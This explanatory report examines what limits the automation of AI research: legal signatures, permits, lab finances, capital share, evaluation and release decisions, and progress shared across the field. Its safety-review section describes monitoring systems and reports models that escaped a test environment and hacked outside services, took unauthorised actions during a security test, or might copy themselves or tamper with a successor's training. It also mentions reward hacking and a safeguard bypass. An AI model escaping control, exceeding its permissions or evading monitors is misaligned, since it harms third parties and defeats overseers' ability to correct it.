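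The other party can also refuse to deal with software. In March 2026 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose AI agent shopped on Amazon for its users. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* reports the court's view that a user's permission didn't override Amazon's express prohibition. A turbine maker could presumably prohibit AI agents too and insist on dealing with people.

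The underlying statutes changed little in 2026. West Virginia's text still had this wording in August. In February, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws including UETA, announced seven new committees, none of which deals with electronic agents (*New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)*, 2026).

### Directors, executives and engineers

Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, has the same rule on automated contracts, in Delaware Code's *Automated transaction* (2024). But its company law requires every director to be "a natural person", which excludes AI systems and other companies. Some legal scholars want to change this requirement, which was still in Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* in August 2026.

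The rule requires very little human labour. A board can have a single member, and directors can approve a decision by electronic message without meeting. The section on officers, such as the chief executive, doesn't repeat the phrase "natural person", although it refers to a "person" holding office. A company could therefore give AI nearly all its management work and keep one human director.

That director would still have a duty to make informed decisions. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, reports from officers and employees, or an outside "person" with relevant expertise. An AI system's analysis doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, a problem that *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) examines. Executives of public companies have a similar difficulty because they must personally certify that they have evaluated their company's internal controls.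 The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) finds it unclear whether the limits set for an AI purchasing agent would count as an internal control.

Large purchases can involve both sets of rules. OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 GW of AMD's chips, with the first gigawatt due to start in the second half of 2026 (OpenAI, 2025). Software could in principle have agreed the price and delivery dates. But AMD also gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as the project reached certain milestones, and a company's board normally has to authorise such a grant.

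Engineers' approval is harder to reduce to a click. US states license individuals as engineers and generally require one of them to put a seal on the structural and electrical plans for a large building. In Texas, engineers may generally seal only work they did themselves or directly supervised. An engineer who sealed a thousand AI-made designs a day without reading them would break this rule and risk her licence. If she read them properly, her review would soon be the slowest part of the project, as human code review already is at Anthropic.

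### Does a signature count against full automation?

Someone who thinks signatures shouldn't count could point out that Abilene's gas permit took only six days. The first building took 483 days from land clearing to operation, so an instant permit would have saved about 1% of the time, even if all work had to stop during the wait. If AI did everything else and people only signed, denying that AI had automated the work would seem pedantic.

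This argument is right when the claim is about labour, such as how many people a company still needs or how much a data centre costs to plan. It also holds for growth when approval is routine, meaning officials must approve any project that meets published conditions. An AI system can check those conditions in advance, so the approval adds only a short, predictable delay. The argument is weaker where the signer must check the work first, as engineers do.

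The opposing view is that approval limits growth even when it takes little work, because the approver can refuse an application however well it is drafted. In July 2026, after a 12-hour hearing, commissioners in Palm Beach County, Florida, voted 5–1 against a data centre of a million square feet (*Palm Beach County nixes proposed Project Tango data center*, The Real Deal, 2026). Six commissioners sitting for 12 hours is 72 hours of work, which is negligible for a project of that size. In September they unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium on the largest AI data centres (Dorsainvil, *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*, 2026).

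This view is right when a claim depends on new data centres and the approver has a real choice. Officials have such a choice in a growing number of places. Prince William County in Virginia voted in September to end automatic approvals for data centres (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*). In November neighbouring Loudoun County, the country's largest data centre hub, paused approvals of data centres and electrical substations for 12 months (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*). A company that had planned to build there would be delayed by about three quarters of the time that Abilene's first building took.

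Some data centre approvals depend on a single commissioner's vote. Commissioners in Stokes County, North Carolina, approved a large data centre 3–2 in September, the second such vote after months of debate, according to Laissle (2026), in *Inside Stokes County's latest vote on the Project Delta data center*.

A refusal in one county matters less if the developer can build in another. Suppose a site needs five approvals and each has a 90% chance. The site gets all five 59% of the time, so a company that wants seven sites would need to apply for about twelve. AI could write the extra applications cheaply, and refusals would then slow the company only a little. But the calculation assumes the decisions are independent. If public opinion turns against data centres across the country, or a national government stops approving them, applying in more places doesn't help.

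These delays matter most for a full-stack explosion, because a fixed delay takes up a larger share of the total time as everything else gets faster. They don't matter for a few months of software progress on existing chips. In the earlier example of machinery that builds more machinery, adding a year's wait for approval to a year's construction would lengthen the doubling time from 1.6 years to two. If machines could copy themselves in days or weeks, as in the last stage of Forethought's industrial explosion, and each new plant needed a major-source permit in Oklahoma, the 30 days in which neighbours can ask for a meeting would be longer than the machines' doubling time, and only lawmakers or regulators could shorten that period.

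## Revenue, fundraising and capital allocation

An AI company needs money for land, turbines and chips, and how much it can raise depends largely on how good its models are. Better models attract customers and make investors more confident. The company spends their money on compute and data, which its researchers use to train better models, and the cycle starts again. People still take part in every step of this *money loop*.

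| Step | AI's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Selling | Already provides the service that customers buy | Set prices and negotiate large contracts |
| Raising capital | Could draft documents and forecasts | Decide whether to invest, and vouch for the accounts |
| Approving budgets | Could compare options | Directors and executives approve the spending |
| Buying compute and data | Could compare suppliers and draft orders | Commit the company, and produce some of the data |
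| Dividing compute | Could predict demand and rank experiments | Choose between research and customers |
| Training a better model | Already writes much of the code and monitors runs | Choose the direction and approve large runs |

Selling probably needs the least human work per dollar. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. Once a customer has connected its software to Claude, it can double its spending without talking to a salesperson. But Anthropic is also trying to move these customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which people have to negotiate.

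Fundraising involves a lot of paperwork that AI could do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls prospectuses, the documents that companies publish before selling shares to the public, mostly repetitive boilerplate. As with permits, the decisions depend on who has authority. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by Anthropic's founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while an independent trust can elect most of the directors. AI could write every document that these decision-makers read, but it would still need their agreement to spend the money.

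Epoch AI's list of research tasks and Anthropic's automation index both leave out sales and fundraising, so they can't be used to measure how much of that work AI does. The division of compute is easier to study. Chan and colleagues propose a survey that would ask, for each important decision, whether AI supplied the options or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. If executives nearly always accepted AI's proposed division of compute, AI would be doing most of the work of allocating it, even though the executives kept the authority to decide.

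### OpenAI's third quarter of 2026

OpenAI's recent results roughly show how far the loop is from paying for itself. The losses below come from *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) and the second-quarter revenue from *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), both articles on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The costs are the revenue plus the loss.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
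| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Implied costs | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Share of costs that revenue covered | 40% | 48% |

Revenue covered a larger share of costs in the third quarter, but the loss grew because costs rose by $4.1 billion and revenue by $3.3 billion. Each extra dollar of costs came with about 80 cents of extra revenue. If that continued, revenue would eventually cover close to 80% of costs, and the loss would keep growing. However, two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and some of the spending is on models that haven't generated revenue yet.

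The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion that OpenAI paid its staff in shares. With that pay included, revenue covered about 43% of costs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, so revenue covered 38% of costs that year.

Over time, OpenAI has to cover most of its operating loss with savings, loans or new investment, though an operating loss isn't the same as cash leaving the company. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off any stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At the third quarter's rate, OpenAI would lose $43.6 billion in a year. Raising that much at this valuation would require selling shares worth about 3.5% of the company.

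Anthropic depends much less than OpenAI on investors to cover its current costs. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so revenue covered 97% of costs. Those costs included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations. The two companies' revenues aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

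Anthropic's risk is further in the future. It has committed about $895 billion to leases and purchases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Kahn reports that Anthropic must pay much of its cloud bill even if its customers use very little, while many of those customers can leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

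### When investors become cautious

Investors can lose confidence for reasons that have nothing to do with a laboratory's models. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that AI shares fell sharply in November 2026. Reuters reports in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, and that they feared the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. The sell-off came just after OpenAI and Anthropic had each increased their quarterly revenue by nearly half.

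Chip shares fell by more than 10% two months in a row, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, so the fall didn't directly lower its valuation, but private investors compare what they are buying with similar listed companies. Two falls of 10% make a combined loss of 19%. If OpenAI's valuation fell by that much, it would have to sell about 4.3% of the company to cover a year's loss, instead of 3.5%. OpenAI could manage that, but it would be in much more trouble if investors stopped buying at any price, or if lenders stopped financing the companies that build its data centres.

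Some of those companies are investors too. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, which is also one of its largest shareholders. If Microsoft became less confident in AI, OpenAI could find it harder both to raise money and to get chips.

The way a company counts revenue can affect confidence in it. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, and that the difference fuelled talk of a bubble. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios) explains that the higher figure counted partners' sales in full, so the lower one didn't mean the business had shrunk.

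### Research, customers and staff

Anthropic's prospectus shows in unusual detail how a laboratory divides its spending. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion, so its costs were about $17 billion. The first two rows use Kahn's figures, and the third is the remainder.

| Cost | Amount | Share of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure for research | $9.7 billion | 57% |
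| Serving customers | $2.4 billion | 14% |
| Everything else, including staff | $4.9 billion | 29% |

The expense reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the same six months, yet it is smaller than Kahn's figure for research alone. One figure may include costs that the other leaves out. If $8.9 billion is the total for research and customers together, research took 73% of the compute spending, compared with 80% on Kahn's figures. Either way, Anthropic spent around three or four times as much on compute for research as on serving customers.

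Epoch AI has separated staff costs from compute for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, but could not do so for Anthropic. It also finds that final training runs take up a minority of research compute at both Chinese companies, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai doesn't. Companies that are catching up may need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders, but three companies are too few to show whether this is true.

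### The capital share of research spending

If AI replaces researchers, a laboratory should spend more of its research budget on compute and less on salaries. Chan and colleagues propose to track this with the *capital share*:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Total spending includes labour, compute and everything else that research needs. Companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes, so the measure should be easy to calculate. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect it confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

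A rising share is hard to interpret by itself. At a hypothetical laboratory, the share could rise because the laboratory replaced most of its researchers with agents, or because it kept them all and trained much larger models.

| | Compute | Staff | Other | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $6 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | 60% |
| Agents replace two thirds of the staff | $7 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 78% |
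| Larger training runs, same staff | $14 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | 78% |

The capital share rises equally in both cases, although only the first involves any automation. Changes in chip prices or waste could also move it. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend also looking at how the company uses its compute. If agents were replacing researchers, the company would use more compute to run models internally, especially compared with running them for customers. In the second case, the additional compute would go to training.

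The table of Anthropic's costs implies that its capital share, meaning compute's share of research spending, was at least about two thirds. This minimum assumes that all of the $4.9 billion in the last row went on research. If EconoTimes' figure is the total for all compute, the minimum is 45%. Yet none of the work in Anthropic's automation index was fully autonomous in August. A laboratory can therefore have a high capital share while people still take part in all its research.

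The measure also counts everything a laboratory pays for compute as capital, including money its suppliers spend on wages. A laboratory with no researchers could have a capital share close to 100% while thousands of people made and repaired its chips. Chan and colleagues mention a broader version, the *network-adjusted capital share*, which they credit to Trammell. It measures how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain.

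Suppose compute accounts for 90% of research spending, and 40% of what the laboratory pays for compute ultimately goes on wages. The ordinary capital share is then 90%, but the network-adjusted share, which excludes those wages, is only 54% (0.9 × 0.6). The ordinary share suits a narrow boundary, while the adjusted share suits a broad one but would be far harder to calculate, because Nvidia's suppliers and their own suppliers would all have to report their wages.

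### Can a software explosion run on chips already paid for?

People who expect a software intelligence explosion can argue that it needs no new money, because a laboratory can keep using the chips it already has for research even if investors refuse to fund more. The argument is good when the laboratory owns its chips outright, since it then pays only for electricity, repairs and space to run them.

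Many laboratories don't own most of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers mainly rent from cloud companies. Anthropic's commitments are largely promises to pay in the future. If it stopped paying, its suppliers could presumably rent the chips to someone else. This supports the opposing argument that the chips have to keep bringing in enough revenue to cover their cost.

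How soon they have to earn it depends on the company's savings. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. Its third-quarter costs, excluding non-cash donation charges, were about $15.5 billion. If Anthropic lost every customer, its cash would last about two years at constant spending, or about one year if its compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI has found. Even a year would cover the first months of a software explosion.

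OpenAI's revenue covers less than half its costs, so it is less able to move chips from serving customers to research. If it moved all of them, its costs would stay roughly the same but its revenue would disappear, and its quarterly loss would almost double, from $10.9 billion to as much as $20.9 billion.

A laboratory may have little reason to drop its customers anyway. On Kahn's figures, moving all of Anthropic's customer compute to research would have increased research compute by about 25%, or 37% using the lower total. In the small model of software progress, the 25% increase would make progress 25% faster if doubling research doubles the speed of progress. But Anthropic would have given up $16.3 billion of revenue in six months. The trade would make sense only if a small lead is worth an enormous amount, as it might be to a company that expects its rivals to start a software explosion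 within weeks.

Investors might also fund an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as Anthropic's core business plan. In its November filing, the company says it may "imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. A laboratory that could demonstrate such progress could probably raise money easily, but if it kept the progress secret, it would have to rely on its savings and sales of its older models.

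A claim about a few months of software progress can leave finance outside the boundary if the laboratory has enough cash. For a claim about growth over several years, investors fall inside the boundary under the accumulable-input test if that growth needs more of their money. In some economic models, including GATE, investment responds to the returns that AI is expected to produce.

A laboratory with enough money can also increase its compute much faster than anyone can build a chip factory. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so the laboratory can outbid other users for existing chips. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, although it cost significantly more than comparable compute under longer contracts. A laboratory whose software suddenly improved would probably do the same, and its progress would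 then come from more chips as well as better software.

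## Evaluation, safety review and release decisions

A better model earns no money and speeds up no research until a company lets somebody use it. Four separate steps come before that, and discussions of "testing and release" tend to treat them as one.

| Step | Question it answers | Does the software loop need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring improvement | Did the change make the model better? | Yes, every time |
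| Testing for danger | Could the model cause harm or escape control? | Only if the company or the law insists on it |
| Approving internal use | May staff and research agents use the model? | It needs the use, but not necessarily a formal approval |
| Approving release | May customers use the model? | No, except through revenue and feedback |

### Measuring whether a change helped

OpenAI says its models improve only when several steps all go right: researchers design a change, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the winning ideas into a core training run. Toner and colleagues also count designing benchmarks among the tasks of research scientists. Evaluation belongs inside even the narrowest boundary, because a laboratory that can't tell good changes from bad ones improves its models only by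 luck.

Evaluation gets harder as agents produce more ideas. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, of which 100 help, and a test passes 90% of the helpful changes and 10% of the useless ones. The laboratory adopts 90 helpful changes and 90 useless ones. If the agents instead propose 10,000 changes and only 100 help, the same test passes 90 helpful changes and 990 useless ones, so only one in twelve adopted changes helps. The laboratory then needs a more accurate test, which often means a larger experiment and more compute.

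Measuring progress is difficult even for outsiders with unusually good access. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate came from an 11-week investigation that covered unreleased models and included interviews with about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. An automated laboratory would have more data about itself, but it would still have to choose which benchmarks to rely on.

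### Testing for danger

CSET's definition of AI R&D leaves out safety research, which GovAI's includes, but safety research is hard to separate in practice because some tests reveal both safety and performance problems. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers intended. A researcher who catches it has found a possible safety problem and learned that the model is worse than its score suggests. OpenAI puts bugs and misaligned behaviour in the same step of its research process, so at least some safety testing would count as AI R&D under either definition.

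AI already does much of this work. In the new monitoring system OpenAI described on August 18, 2026, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

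Monitoring uses compute that could otherwise go to research. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much compute as the monitored inference (running a model rather than training it). With a fixed number of chips, adding 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of inference reduces the inference that can be run by about 17% (100/120 ≈ 0.83). The laboratory as a whole loses a smaller share of its compute, since only some of it goes to inference that needs monitoring.

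### Internal use comes before release

The software loop depends on a new model working on the next one, which it can do even if no customer uses it. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company.

Suppose a laboratory trains a new generation of its model every three months and releases nothing for a year. It could go through four generations, each helping to build the next, while customers still used the last model released before that year. The laboratory would give up revenue, which matters more to some companies than others. It would also give up feedback from millions of customers, who try things that a company's own staff never think of. This feedback probably matters less for coding and research ability, which staff test every day, than for medicine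 or law.

A test just before release therefore comes too late to control the loop. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, says that before release a misaligned model might set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company that is developing it, or tamper with the training of its successor. It adds that testing the final version could not have caught that summer's Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

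Even the decision to approve internal use can come too late, because a model in reinforcement learning may be running code and using tools before anyone has decided whether staff should work with it. OpenAI had alignment tests that could block internal use of GPT-6 Astra, but it could run them only after much of the model's training.

### OpenAI's training pause in July and August 2026

People at OpenAI still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its models. In July they chose to pause after OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, along with four other services that Fortune (2026) says OpenAI did not name.

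| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| July 20 | After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran code for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions |
| July 20 to August 6 | Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply, a period that included a two-week pause on the latest models intended for release |
| August 7 | Early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities led to further restrictions on that model |
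| The following week | Compute for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while compute for other models rose by 17.2% |
| August 18 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| September 3 | It released GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI says that in August, an increase in compute for other models offset about 85% of the fall for Astra. This implies that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the compute in these workloads just before August 7, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

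How much this slowed progress depends on how well experiments on smaller or older models can replace those on the largest ones, and researchers disagree about that. OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't estimate how much progress was lost.

How much R&D on Astra slowed between July 20 and August 6 depends on what counts as R&D. Most of the compute that still went to Astra-class experiments in that period was for testing safety and security improvements. GovAI's definition of AI R&D includes those experiments, but CSET's probably excludes most of them, so R&D on Astra slowed more by CSET's measure.

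Anthropic made a similar decision. According to Fortune (2026), it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both companies were reportedly preparing for stock market listings at valuations of around a trillion dollars, so they had strong reasons to keep going.

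Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants such slowdowns to become common. In an essay published on September 6, he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay. The pause slowed OpenAI for some weeks, but the company still released Astra 27 days after restricting it.

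### Government control of access

Governments can also cut off access to a model. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

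Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the method that turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, and said that other public models could find them too. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

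The order affected research as well as sales, because it covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, even those working in the United States. Export law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the country as a "deemed export". If a laboratory has many foreign researchers, such an order could immediately cut off much of its workforce from its best model.

An order of this kind would affect an automated laboratory less. AI agents have no nationality, so if a few American executives supervised agents that did all the research, a ban on access by foreign nationals would cut off customers but leave the software loop running. To stop the loop, the government would have to restrict training or internal use directly. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block "unsafe deployments" through a transparent process set out in law, but such a power would not stop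 the loop either if it covered only public deployments.

### Embedded evaluators and auditors

Companies have also begun to let outsiders examine models during development. Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

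METR has disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold for automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the company itself decides whether they have, and METR can publish its disagreement but can't stop a training run by doing so.

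Redactions limit how much the public can learn from such a disagreement. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's separate assessment of the pace of research, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still report its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had made redactions, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look at training, evaluations and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect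 deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also finds that it falls short, but he welcomes it and considers the four evaluators good choices. Even with limited access, covering internal use is an advance over tests of the finished model.

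More outsiders will take part in safety review. On December 3, the White House published deadlines that its AI task force had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet all the commitments before an auditor has examined any of its models.

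### Does human approval prevent full automation?

Suppose AI does every research task at a laboratory, but no large training run starts until a committee of five people approves it. Someone could reasonably deny that development there is fully automated. CSET's formal definition requires AI to drive the entire process, and this process stops whenever the committee says no. The pauses of summer 2026 show that companies sometimes stop even when they lose a great deal by stopping.

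The opposing view is that the committee governs an automated process, just as people call a metro line driverless even though a controller can halt the trains. Chan and colleagues similarly measure the extent of automation separately from oversight, which they define as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. A highly automated laboratory could have a lot of oversight or very little.

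A legal example favours this second view. Chan and colleagues mention that policymakers may have to decide whether to require a minimum level of human involvement in AI R&D. If a law required one human signature on every training run, full automation would be impossible under the strict view, however capable AI became. Repealing the law could then make development fully automated overnight without any change in the technology, which would be odd for a measure of AI's abilities.

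But some approvers also do research. When committee members find errors in the experiments or choose the better of two training plans, they contribute labour as well as authority, so the laboratory still depends on human researchers. The people OpenAI pages about a security alert also contribute both, because they have to investigate the alert before they can decide whether to stop the activity that triggered it.

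The result of the removal test here depends, strangely, on what happens when the committee doesn't respond. If runs go ahead unless someone objects, removing the committee would speed up progress, and the test would put its members outside the boundary. If runs wait for a signature, removing the committee would stop progress, and the same five people would look indispensable. Cotra's version avoids this problem by removing only technical staff, so a company could pass it with its approval committee still in place.

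For claims about labour, it makes sense to treat approval as governance rather than as part of research and development, as with permits for data centres. But a forecast of progress has to include anyone who can stop the work. If the forecast covers only a few months, the approvals that matter are those for training and internal use.

Faster research would also put pressure on the approvers. If a laboratory produced a new generation of models every four weeks, the pace in OpenAI's example for its Critical threshold, a two-week review would take up half of every cycle. Toner and colleagues expect competition to leave less time for human review and automated research to produce fewer results that people can understand. A company could keep its committee but cut the review to an afternoon. The five members would still hold a veto, but over work they hadn't had time to understand. This would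 not meet Chan and colleagues' definition of oversight, which requires understanding as well as control.

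## One laboratory or the whole field

The *unit of automation* is the body a claim is about, such as one laboratory, one country's industry or the whole field. The same facts can support a claim about one laboratory but contradict it when it is made about the field. If AI does all the work of a laboratory's own researchers, the laboratory has automated its research, even if most of the ideas behind its models still come from people elsewhere. Similarly, a committee at one company can delay that company's training runs without delaying its rivals'.

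Definitions of AI R&D often don't specify whether they cover one laboratory or the whole field. Toner and colleagues write about the process "at the level of an organization or ecosystem of organizations", but automating one organization is very different from automating an ecosystem of them. Cotra's 25% test applies to the leading company, and everyone outside that company keeps working.

### What a laboratory takes from outside

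Much of what outsiders supply, like human text, is a stock that a laboratory can keep using after the supply stops. The last column of the table shows what the laboratory would then lose.

| From outside | Example | What the laboratory loses if outsiders stop |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | The Transformer, the network design behind most language models, which came from Google | New papers |
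| Open software | Python and the free libraries that researchers use with it | Bug fixes and new versions |
| Rival models | Answers from a stronger model, which a weaker model can learn from | Better models to learn from |
| Suppliers' engineering | Nvidia's chips and the software for programming them | New chips |
| Newly trained staff | Researchers who arrive from universities and rivals | Recruits, though an automated laboratory needs fewer |

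Most of these losses would take time to matter. A laboratory could spend months testing published ideas that it hadn't yet tried.

### Removing one laboratory's researchers or everyone's

Suppose a laboratory's own researchers produce 30% of the algorithmic progress it uses, and the other 70% comes from outside. Both numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores chips. The table gives the speed of the laboratory's algorithmic progress, relative to normal, after people leave and AI takes over their work.

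| Who leaves | AI fully matches them | AI does half as much |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own researchers | 100% | 85% |
| All AI researchers everywhere, and every laboratory has the AI | 100% | 50% |
| All AI researchers everywhere, but only this laboratory has the AI | 30% | 15% |

If AI that does half as much as the people it replaces takes over only the laboratory's own research, the laboratory slows by only 15% and passes Cotra's test. If the same AI replaced everyone in the field, progress would slow by 50%. In the bottom row, even a laboratory that has completely automated its own research loses 70% of its progress when everyone else stops.

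A laboratory that borrows progress from others can pass the test more easily. In this example, the AI would need to be only slightly more than a sixth as productive as the researchers it replaced. A laboratory that borrowed 80% of its progress would pass without any AI. This is a good reason to apply the test only to the leading laboratory, which presumably borrows less than most.

The example overstates the laboratory's speed because it treats borrowed ideas as ready to use. Somebody has to notice a promising paper, reconstruct the method and test it. If the AI were also only half as good at this, borrowed progress would fall from 70% to 35%, and the laboratory would run at 50% of its normal speed, the same speed as if every researcher in the world had left.

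Nobody can run the removal test on the whole field, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* considers a milder version. It predicts that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

### How much progress laboratories share

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much progress is shared across the field. It compares the benchmark scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its statistical model attributes the differences in scores to four sources: training compute, progress common to the whole field, each developer's own advantage, and whatever made a particular model better or worse than the same developer's other models.

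Progress shared across the field made training compute 7.5 times as effective over the period. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek also got 2.3 times as much out of its compute, and Microsoft 60.5 times as much. When the shared gain is multiplied by each developer's own advantage, that advantage accounts for about 29% of the combined gain for DeepSeek and 67% for Microsoft, measured on a logarithmic scale.

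This is only a rough check on the invented 30%. The common gain is a change over time, while a developer's advantage is a comparison with small developers. A laboratory may have invented a method that everyone now uses, so common progress isn't necessarily borrowed. Some of a developer's advantage may also come from outside, because Mertens and colleagues count the use of "teacher models" as part of it.

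Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the most capable models, far more than either kind of algorithmic progress. The training compute of the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. Chips were therefore probably the most important thing a leading laboratory got from outside. But the data end only a few months after the first reasoning models appeared, and a study of training compute can't show how much research it took to use that compute well.

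### How quickly rivals catch up

Laboratories also learn from each other when researchers change jobs, gossip, or reconstruct a method from public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers released their own within months, and some used several times less training compute. Knowing that something is possible may itself speed up imitation, because rivals become willing to put more effort into it.

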